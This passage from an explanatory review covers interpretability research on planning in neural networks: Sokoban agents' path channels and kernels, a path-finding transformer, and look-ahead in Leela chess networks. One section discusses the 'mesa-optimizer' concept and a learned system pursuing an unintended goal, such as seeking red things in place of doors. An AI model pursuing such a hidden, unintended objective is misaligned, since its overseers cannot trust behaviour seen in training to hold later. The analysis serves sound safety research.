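The decoded routes satisfy Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan, which does not require evaluation. Bush and colleagues' definition requires evaluation, but their evidence that the network evaluates plans comes largely from selected examples. They published five in which the network abandoned an unworkable route and five in which it redirected one of two boxes heading for the same target. All ten come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, and they read the plans from different layers in different examples. They did not count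 how often the network corrected a bad route, kept a bad route or abandoned a good one.

Even when the decoded route changes from bad to good, the network may not have evaluated the bad one. If information about a distant wall is still spreading through the network's representation of the board, the probe will decode a forecast that doesn't yet fully account for the wall. The route can then improve as that information spreads.

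Taufeeque and colleagues found a level where their agent kept trying to put two boxes onto the same target and never resolved the conflict. Their agent is a different network, so this does not contradict the examples, but it shows why a count would be useful.

They also looked for signs that the network compares plans by their value. Probes on whole layers explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variance in its estimate of future reward. Averaging the activations over the board first worked nearly as well, so the probes were probably measuring how many squares the agent would step on, since each step reduces the reward by the same amount. Probes on single squares did worse, and the team saw no sign in them of separate values for rival plans.

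In some levels, the decoded plan changed from one route to another, but the researchers found no evidence that the network held both routes at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, as they define the term.

The corridor edits are better evidence of evaluation than the examples, because Bush and colleagues measured their success rate over 200 levels and compared it with that of random vectors. The network changed a planned push when that push conflicted with a later step. Whether this counts as predicting consequences depends on how strictly one defines prediction. A learned rule such as "do not leave a box on a square that the agent must cross" might be enough to produce the change. To find out whether the network contains such rules, researchers have to examine its weights.

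### Other networks and another game

The DRC's grid layout suits Sokoban unusually well, so Bush and colleagues repeated their tests on two other networks. One had a single layer and nine ticks per move, and the other had nine layers and one tick. Both networks represented the agent's steps and the box pushes, and the team could steer both networks. In the nine-layer network, editing the box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box routes but only one changes them.

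They also tested a ResNet, which has no recurrence and so starts afresh at every move. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth of its 24 blocks, and probes for the agent's steps until about the sixteenth. This fits the idea that the network computes the box routes first. Steering worked best at the first block, earlier than the blocks where the probes scored highest. Taufeeque and colleagues could also decode long plans from their own ResNet, but these did not improve from one move to the next, as expected of a network without memory. A network can therefore represent a plan without recurrence, but recurrence lets it continue working on the plan.

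The DRC can also use its plans on boards larger than any it has seen. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of their network, which accepts only boards of one size, with probes for the next action. The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions, so it learned a more general method than memorizing familiar boards. But in a series of long zigzag levels, the network solved every board up to 15 × 15 and none larger, however much extra time it had.

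The evidence is much thinner in Mini PacMan, a game in which an agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on the game and first looked for the same representation of the agent's future steps, but found little sign of it. They had more success with probes for the squares that the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often towards a pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. But the team settled on this target only after some experimentation, the scores were fairly low, and they reported no steering experiments. The result suggests that the network represents where the agent will go, but not that it plans.

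*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes the Station, an environment in which several language models run experiments, write papers and read each other's work. Du and Chung gave the models a trained Sokoban agent and asked the original question of whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. They withheld Bush and colleagues' paper and turned off web access.

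Du and Chung had divided the paper into 11 findings beforehand. Over three runs, the Station's reports recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8 per cent. Two other AI research systems recovered between 6.1 and 19.2 per cent. The Station did best at decoding future steps and less well at working out how plans form and at steering the agent. It did not recover the finding that plans grow from both boxes and targets.

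This gives some support to the probing results, because the models had to choose what to look for. It is not a fully independent replication, since Chung is an author of both papers and the scoring rewarded agreement with the original. The models were released in 2026, a year after Bush and colleagues' paper, so their training data may also have included it. Memory alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because the other systems used the same models and did far worse. The failure to find bidirectional planning is hard to interpret. Du and Chung report that the models generally struggled with findings that built on earlier ones, so they may have missed a real pattern. But the evidence for that pattern still comes from examples that Bush and colleagues selected.

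## Reading a planning algorithm from the Sokoban network's weights

Probes showed that the Sokoban network's activations contain a route, and steering showed that the agent follows it, but neither method shows how the network produces the route. To find out, researchers have to examine the weights, which determine how activity at one square affects activity at the next. The weights are the same in every level, so an operation found there does not depend on which examples the researchers chose to publish.

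In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the algorithm from the weights of the network that Taufeeque and colleagues probed in 2024. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Channels affect each other through kernels, which are 3 × 3 blocks of weights. To update a square, the network multiplies the nine values in and around that square by the nine weights and adds up the results. If the only large weight is the one for the square on the left, the kernel copies every value one square to the right. We can therefore tell from the weights what such a kernel contributes in any level.

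### A direction for every square

The team inspected every channel by hand, guessed what it represented and tested the guesses. They classed 59 of the 96 as path channels, which together hold the agent's plan. Twenty of these represent the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square, ten represent the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. If the "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, for example, the agent will push a box right from there. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, eight represent the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

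The path channels keep track of which of two crossing paths comes first, which the map of arrows found by the earlier probes did not always show. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover steps 10 to 50. Suppose the agent will push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down from the same square. The short-term channels represent the push to the right, while a long-term channel stores the push down. The channel for "right" suppresses the short-term channel for "down" until the first push happens. The long-term channel then passes its activity to the short-term channel for "down".

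To turn a route into a move, the network copies the box's path into the agent channels and shifts it by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Other channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square and send it to the output. The network therefore derives its action from the route rather than adding the route after it has chosen an action.

### Growing routes from both ends

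The encoder kernels, which process the picture first, detect boxes and targets a few squares away. They start short path segments, some leading out of boxes and others leading into targets.

Extension kernels then lengthen these segments. For the direction "right", a forward kernel copies activity to the next square on the right, which extends a path forward from a box. A backward kernel copies activity to the left, which extends a path back from a target towards where a box would come from. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. The encoder and the channels that mark fixed features add negative values at walls and targets, which stop the path from growing.

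Bush and colleagues had inferred from selected examples that plans grow from both boxes and targets. The forward and backward kernels are much better evidence for this, because they are part of the network's weights and so are the same on every level.

The kernels also encode rules of the game, such as that a box pushed right moves one square right. Taufeeque and colleagues call them a transition model, though the version published in 2026, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, more cautiously describes them as part of one. A complete model would also predict how moving one box changes what the agent can do with the others, but this network plans for each box separately. Still, unlike a successor representation, the network stores single steps and joins them into a new route for each level.

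### Backing out of a dead end

The same kernels let the network abandon a route. The team showed this on a 20 × 20 level where the path growing back from the target forked, with one branch going straight up and the other turning left. The straight branch had stronger activity, so the path followed it, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall.

The channel became strongly negative at the second wall. The extension kernels copy both negative and positive values, so the negative activity spread back along the branch towards the fork and weakened the straight branch until the other branch could become active. The path then grew along the new branch and met the path coming from the box.

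To check that the negative values caused this, the researchers made the values near the second wall positive. The network then drew a route through the wall instead of backing out. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when a planned step had lost more than half its activity next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to negative values serving other functions in short-term channels, such as choosing between two directions.

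### Choosing between two equally good routes

The network makes this choice through mutual inhibition. Kernels between the short-term box channels subtract each direction's activity from that of the others at the same square, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains active. The team calls this a winner-takes-all mechanism. The mechanism does not act on the long-term channels, so choosing the next push does not erase plans for later ones.

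In the main example, the agent can push a box to its target by two equally long routes: down then right, or right then down. On the first move, encoder kernels start both routes, with similar activity for "down" and "right" at the box's square. Over the next few ticks, extension kernels lengthen both routes and add the turns. By the end of the second move, "down" dominates at the box's square because its channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly than the "right" channel.

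A made-up example shows how such a small difference can determine which direction is chosen. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and each update adds half of a direction's own value and subtracts half of the other's. The values change to 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, then 0.66 and 0.34, then 0.82 and 0.18. Without the subtraction, both values would keep growing.

When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero in the real network, both routes also stayed active, and neither suppressed the other. This is direct evidence about an unchosen alternative. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign that the network held two routes at once, but in this level it does for a short time. The weights show how the two routes compete and how one loses, which matters because a forecast could also include both routes. The example does not show that the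 network prefers better routes, because neither route was better.

### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they have stored should harm the agent more than erasing what other channels have stored. The researchers replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have produced if it had started with a blank memory one move earlier. This removes what the channels built up over earlier moves but keeps their immediate response to the board. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels erased does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3 per cent.

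They also edited individual channels to make the agent take a different action, and counted an edit as a success if it could produce any of the alternatives. The table compares the results with the best-case scores for the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that worked (%) |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3 |
| Earlier probe for box pushes | 82.5 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 |
| Earlier probe for the agent's steps | 20.7 |
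| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Next-action channels across the whole board | 99.7 |

The improvement over the probe is small enough to be due to chance for boxes, but it is much larger for the agent's steps. About half of the edits for the agent's steps still failed. The researchers attribute this to the agent channels having no effect while the agent is pushing a box. They did not exclude those moments.

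Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also developed short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels. Most of them had the pattern of mutual inhibition. The team identified the channels in these networks with an automatic method, which was only moderately accurate against their own labels (an F1 score of 73.7 per cent). The published averages of the kernels also look tidier than the individual kernels, and most of the "box down" kernels in the main network do not show the ideal pattern. The account therefore describes what many kernels do together, and a single kernel may do something else as well.

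The network could solve the level with the two walls on a 20 × 20 board but not on a 30 × 30 or 40 × 40 board. It failed on the larger two because activity in the path channels faded as a route grew, and the plan did not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. If a route keeps 85 per cent of its activity at each new square, for example, only 9 per cent is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 85 per cent to 102 per cent and stop the decline.

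When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2, the network solved the 40 × 40 version, and its limit on zigzag levels rose from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25. When they multiplied the kernels by 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic. These results fit the idea that routes spread from square to square and need the right strength to do so. The effect can't be attributed to the extension kernels alone, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that update the memory, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well.

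### Are the activations values?

Taufeeque and colleagues compare activity in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. High activity keeps a route under consideration, negative activity eliminates it, and the network chooses the route with the strongest activity. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, more loosely call this "sort of a value function".

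The looser phrase is more accurate, because the activity ignores the length of a route. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, so a 13-step route should be worth 0.6 points less than a seven-step one, all else being equal. To test whether the network takes this into account, the team built a level with a route of each length and set the starting activations so that both routes were complete except for the last two squares. The network finished both and chose the longer one, because that route reached the target in a straight line and so arrived with more activity. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

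In normal play, the network builds both routes from the beginning, at about one square per operation. The shorter route usually connects first and then suppresses the other, so the agent seems to prefer short routes even though it does not compare their lengths.

This doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search also finds the shortest path without comparing lengths, because the shortest path is the first to reach the goal. The network also evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, as Bush and colleagues require, but only in a limited sense. It detects when a route runs into a wall and abandons it, which tests whether a route works but not how good it is. In the small maze with rewards of 6 and 10, a network with only these mechanisms would find both corridors open and have no reason to favour the one with the 10. Sokoban doesn't require more than this, since every target is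 worth the same.

The network also estimates future reward in a separate output, but the agent does not use this estimate to choose a route.

The account also does not establish whether the network predicts that one push will block a later one or just follows a rule against such pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changed the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

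### The claim to have found a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that their network is a "mesa-optimizer". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced this AI safety term for a trained system that is itself an optimiser. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A system can produce good results without being an optimiser. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle only because a person optimised its design.

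Such a system could pursue an unintended goal. For example, if every door in an agent's training mazes is red, the agent may learn to seek red things instead of doors. Its behaviour would look correct until the agent encountered a blue door. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, so examining its weights is a reasonable way to find out.

The Sokoban network fits the first half of the definition fairly well, because it generates partial routes, abandons some and selects among the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that it also has its own objective, which differs harmlessly from the training reward by leaving out the penalty for each step.

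That part of the argument is weaker because the researchers did not find a separate representation of an objective that the network uses to score routes. The aim of reaching targets is implicit in the kernels that start paths there. The activity that decides between routes also reflects things that hardly count as goals, such as whether a path arrived in a straight line. The researchers interpret the test with the 13-square route as showing that the network values finding a valid plan quickly over finding a short one, but the same choice could be a side effect of how activity spreads. The lack of a penalty for length may be a shortcut in pursuing the training objective rather than a different objective.

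Whether a network counts as a learned optimizer depends on the definition, as an earlier project by the same research group shows. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post, describes a network that marks dead ends as negative and spreads the marks until only the correct path remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. The mazes had only one path between any two points, so the network never had to choose between working routes. The Sokoban network is a better example because it does have to choose, but its range of goals is also very narrow.

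### A transformer that works backwards through a tree

A network can build a route backwards from the goal without the Sokoban network's grid. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a similar method in a six-layer transformer. Each prompt listed the connections in a random 16-point tree, then the goal (the tip of a branch) and the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal, and did so correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

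At a fork, the network has to identify which branch leads to the goal before it can write the next point. It does this by working backwards from the goal. The first layer stores each point's parent (the point above it) alongside the point itself, and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer. Each later layer looks up the parent of the point it has reached, so the network can climb up to five levels. Working backwards is easier because a parent can have several children, whereas reaching the root only requires following one parent after another, as *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains.

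Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with a method called causal scrubbing. If their account is right, the third layer's attention output, for example, should depend only on which point lies two levels above the goal. They replaced each such output with one from a different tree that had the same point in that position. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps. Causal scrubbing tests what the activations represent, whereas ordinary patching may show only that they affect the network's output.

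For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other points at once, stores the resulting pieces of path at positions in the prompt that it no longer needs, and joins them. Replacing these pieces with ones from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little on paths of five, but a large effect on longer ones.

Like the Sokoban network, this transformer works back from the goal and builds several pieces of a route in parallel. But only one path connects the root to the goal, so it can look ahead and find the right branch without evaluating alternatives. When the goal is too far away, its last two layers use a fallback that comes closer to evaluation. They favour child nodes that have children of their own, since a node without any is a dead end unless it is the goal. This rule distinguishes between the available options, but it looks only one step ahead.

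## Look-ahead in chess networks

In the tree task, the transformer had only one correct path to find, and in Sokoban every target is worth the same. Chess is harder because an opponent replies to each move and different lines of play lead to positions of very different value. The neural networks in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, choose good moves under these conditions, and several teams have searched them for signs of future moves.

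### Playing without the search

Leela normally uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a neural network on many possible future positions, concentrating on the promising ones. The network's policy output gives a probability for each legal move, and its value output estimates who will win. Researchers can turn off the search and play the policy's most probable move after one pass through the network, so that any look-ahead must happen inside the network. A bot that plays this way has reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs.

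The network's training does not settle whether it looks ahead. The network learned from games that an earlier version played with search, and it was trained to predict how often the search had tried each move. It could do so by recognising types of position and recalling what usually works (a cached policy), or by doing part of the search's calculation itself.

Most of the research examines one version of the network, a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Each layer has 24 attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in a given position. At the end, the network scores each move using the activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). If the network represents future moves in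 the same way, researchers should find those representations in the activations at the squares involved.

### Hard puzzles and altered boards

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the starting player's second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

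The team wanted puzzles that a network could not easily solve by recognising patterns, so they discarded any in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters instead of 109 million, gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept only those in which the large network gave each of the player's correct moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

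For activation patching, they also needed a second version of each board in which the winning move no longer worked. They generated hundreds of candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced the large network's probability for the original move to below 10 per cent but barely affected the small network. From these, they chose the one that changed the small network's output least. In the knight puzzle, for instance, a black piece that could capture on h4 would ruin the mate without making the knight's move look any worse at first sight.

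They then ran the network on the original board and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that move.

### The third move's target square

In early layers, the altered square mattered most because it was the only difference between the boards. In late layers, the target square of the first move mattered most because the network reads its answer there. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares with none of these roles, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

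Information about the third move must reach the first move's square to affect the choice. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that carries it there. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the head's largest weight was the one that passes information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

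Another experiment tested whether the network computes what the third move would achieve. The team identified 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they blocked information from leaving that move's target square, except to the square the piece would come from. In the knight puzzle, this would stop the rook heads from passing on what a rook on h4 could attack. In lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, had little effect.

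This experiment is the study's best evidence that the network predicts consequences, because the blocked information is about a piece on a square that the piece has not yet reached. But these heads probably have simpler uses too, and the experiment does not show exactly what information they pass on.

Finally, the team trained a probe to find the third move's target. It gives each square *y* the score

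s(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h₁ + c

where h_y is the list of activations at that square and h₁ the list at the first move's target. Training adjusts the matrices U and V and the constant c. An attention head computes its weights in much the same way, so the probe tests whether a head could find the square. It was correct for 92 per cent of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. Such high accuracy was possible partly because the team had selected puzzles with one clear line that the network plays correctly.

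### Whether the selection created the result

The team chose the 22,500 puzzles, 2.5 per cent of the original set, because they seemed likely to require look-ahead, and chose the altered boards for a similar reason. We therefore cannot infer from the results how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, where recognising a familiar type of position may be enough. Jenner and colleagues describe their findings as an existence proof and do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

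The selection does not account for the results, though, because nothing in the filters refers to the third move's target square or to the head in layer 12. A network that chose its moves without representing that square should not have shown such a large effect there. However, the filters changed the mix of puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17 per cent of selected puzzles, where zeroing the single weight in layer 12 had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. That head may be specialised for sacrifices, so it would be wrong to treat it as the network's general method of looking ahead.

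The causal evidence also does not show a role for the opponent's reply. Patching the reply's target square had no comparable effect, even when that square differed from the first move's. This is odd for a system that calculates variations, since the third move is usually good only after a particular reply. The team suggests that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the best reply does not make the first move look worse.

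### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended these tests to longer lines and found that the results depended heavily on which moves shared a square. When the player moved to a square, the opponent captured there, and the player's next move went somewhere else, patching the square of that next move had a strong effect. The effect was weak when the player instead recaptured on the square where the opponent had just moved. The same pattern appeared for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. In some types of puzzle, the head in layer 12 also carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square.

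This regularity suggests that the network applies one mechanism at different depths, which would be simpler than learning a separate rule for each. At least one type of five-move puzzle did not fit the pattern. Cruz also found that the head in layer 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more when it did not.

The evidence is weak for the seventh move, the player's fourth. Only about 2,200 puzzles were suitable, even after Cruz relaxed the filter to include those where the small network gave the first move up to 20 per cent probability. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one on a random network. The network probably uses the third move and often the fifth, but the seventh seems close to its limit.

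Probes could also decode the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching those squares had little direct effect here too. The network may use information about the replies that is spread over several squares, which patching one square at a time would miss.

### Two lines in one position

All these tests examine only the best line, so they are evidence of look-ahead but not of search. A network could recognise that a sacrifice on g6 is promising, fill in the moves that follow, and use them to confirm the sacrifice without representing any alternative.

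To test for alternatives, Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz excluded checkmates, which the network seems to process differently, and used altered boards that spoiled both lines. Only around 600 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions.

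Patching the third move's square in either of the two lines often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. The language-model studies of unchosen routes did not include this kind of intervention.

However, the way the network turns scores into probabilities is enough to explain the increase for line A. The probabilities must add to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose A and B are the only legal moves and both score 2, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. If patching lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to 73 per cent, although A's score hasn't changed. The experiment supports the view that the later move in each line contributes to that line's score. In further tests, the head in layer 12 seemed to carry information along each line separately.

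This is fairly good evidence that the network can represent two lines in a single pass, but it comes from a small and unusual sample. The four groups of puzzles with published results contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 positions. In half to two thirds of all the positions, the two first moves still had noticeably different probabilities, which may have reduced the effects. The alternatives were also moves that the network rated almost equally, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it follows up moves that it rates poorly.

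Leela's output always favours the highest score. If each score reflects how its line would turn out, the network performs a shallow search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. But it would behave the same way if it had learned a collection of patterns, each of which recognises one promising combination and raises the score of its first move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

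### Separate pathways for separate moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to study how a network handles rival moves. It approximated the computations in each layer of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, with simpler units called features. Each layer has 16,384 features for its attention and another 16,384 for the rest of its computation. Only 30 of each kind are active on any square, which makes them easier to interpret. One feature marks an opponent's knight, and another marks squares that an opponent's rook defends along a row.

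To find which features contribute to a move, the team removed each active feature and measured how much the move's probability changed. They then tested how removing one important feature changed the others. They call the resulting network of features the move's "reasoning pathway".

In their main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. When the team copied the feature for "defended by an opponent's rook" onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent, which makes sense because a rook defending h7 could capture the queen. But when they removed the feature for White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. Relevant facts about the attack therefore affected the network's output, but an irrelevant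 one had enough influence to change its top move.

Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways of the two most probable moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 7.05 per cent, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17 per cent for randomly chosen features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63 per cent. In these confident positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1 per cent and features in the other move's pathway by 1.8 per cent.

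Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. Their measurements show that BT4 processes different moves largely separately, but its design makes this likely whether or not it looks ahead. It scores each move using two squares, which often differ between moves. They found that the important features gather on those squares in later layers, and that moves starting from the same square share more features (13.7 per cent). The measures also count a feature for "knight here" in the same way as one for a future threat, so the pathways could be separate without representing any future moves.

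The weak links between pathways suggest that BT4 does little to compare moves before its output. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, rival routes suppress each other through specific weights. An average over many pairs of features could hide a few strong links of that kind, but the published figures show no sign of them. BT4 may simply score its moves in parallel and favour the highest score only at the final step.

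### Solutions that the network finds and drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in August 2025 and later revised, Sandmann and colleagues tested whether look-ahead determines the move when it is present and affects the choice. They used the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied.

The logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped early. It takes the activations after a given layer, leaves out everything that later layers would add, and converts the result into move probabilities. Play generally gets stronger the later the network stops, so these early choices are meaningful. In a tournament between the layers, the choices after the second-to-last stage earned a rating of 1,670, and the full network's earned 2,268.

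Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 hard puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct first move was the top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. After the correct first move, the network can follow the winning line, giving each of the player's remaining moves in it a probability above 50 per cent. In one puzzle, a rook sacrifice had a probability of 88 per cent after layer 10 and 12 per cent in the output.

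Look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. As before, patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. A probe could find that square in up to 79 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles the network solves. The team counted look-ahead as present if patching this square had a larger effect than 95 per cent of patches to random squares. By this measure, it was present in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.

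That does not prove that look-ahead found the solution. An intermediate layer might favour the right move by luck, especially since early layers tend to favour captures and 77.9 per cent of the correct moves are captures. The correct move was still ranked first just before the last layer in only 43.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles. The team therefore took 2,068 puzzles in which the correct move was still first and look-ahead was present, and cut the single weight in layer 12 that carries information back from the third move. The correct move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Also cutting a similar weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. Look-ahead was thus necessary for many of these solutions, though perhaps not for most.

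### Steering against safe play

Of the puzzles whose solutions the network drops, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they used scoring rules from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, to measure how each layer's preferred moves would affect king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and later layers increasingly favoured defence.

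They then found a direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations in the opposite direction just before the last layer. They chose the strength of the push using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With the same push, the network solved 71.7 per cent of 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside that set.

This is strong evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the push does more than recover dropped solutions. With the push, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so a network that takes more risks will solve more of them whether or not it has already found the answer. The network gained 519 puzzles with the push but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

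A steering experiment supports the idea of an override more directly. When the team steered the network at layer 2, near the start, about three quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles still appeared in the last layer. The earlier layers treated the correct move much as before, so the steering seems to have worked mainly by weakening whatever normally suppresses that move at the end.

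Sandmann and colleagues ran these positions through the search that had produced the network's training targets, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits. If the positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution, so the training objective doesn't explain its failure to do so.

Look-ahead has a causal role in these puzzles, because disrupting it makes the correct move less likely, but it does not determine which move the network chooses. A researcher who assumed that it did would mispredict the network's move in thousands of positions, and someone who saw only the network's wrong moves might conclude that it had not looked ahead.

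### Can a fixed amount of computation be reasoning?

Leela's network performs the same number of steps in every position, however hard. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model cannot do principled reasoning on its own because it takes a constant amount of time to produce each token. Principled reasoning, such as searching for a plan, can take far longer on some problems than on others, so the paper concludes that the model must be retrieving something approximate. This argument should apply equally to one pass through a chess network.

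A network with 15 layers cannot follow lines of unlimited length, so its performance should get worse as the line it must follow gets longer. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on puzzles that end in checkmate.

| Puzzle | Moves in the line, counting both players | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 1 | 99.6% |
| Mate in two | 3 | 97.0% |
| Mate in three | 5 | 89.0% |
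| Mate in four | 7 | 77.6% |
| Mate in five | 9 | 70.7% |

The decline is consistent with a limit on look-ahead depth, as is the weak evidence for the seventh move in the older network. But longer combinations are also rarer and harder to recognise from patterns, which could also explain the decline. The 70.7 per cent on nine-move lines is higher than one would expect if the network had to trace every line to the end. The network may choose many correct first moves because they look promising after a few steps, or because it has learned that such moves often work.

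But a network with limited depth could still search within that limit. A program that examined every line of three moves, with 30 legal moves at each turn, would check 27,000 lines and then stop. It would fail on longer combinations, but it would still be searching. A transformer can also process many squares and moves at once, so a fixed number of layers allows more work than the same number of sequential steps. The experiments on the third and fifth moves suggest that Leela's network does something like this limited search in some positions, though it probably doesn't examine every line.

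The argument also gives the wrong explanation for some failures. BT4 ranked another move above an immediate checkmate, and about a fifth of the forgotten puzzles are mates in two. These lines are well within the depth that the networks can handle, and in the forgotten puzzles an intermediate layer had already ranked the right move first before the network output a different one. The networks therefore had enough computation to find the answer.

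More computation can still correct the mistake. When Sandmann and colleagues turned Leela's search back on, the program found the right first move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles when it could examine up to 8 positions, 92.0 per cent with 128 and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. Each run of the network took a fixed amount of computation, but the program could use the results of one run to decide which position to examine next. A language model can similarly do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, so the limit on computation per token does not apply to the whole answer.

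## Planned words in language models

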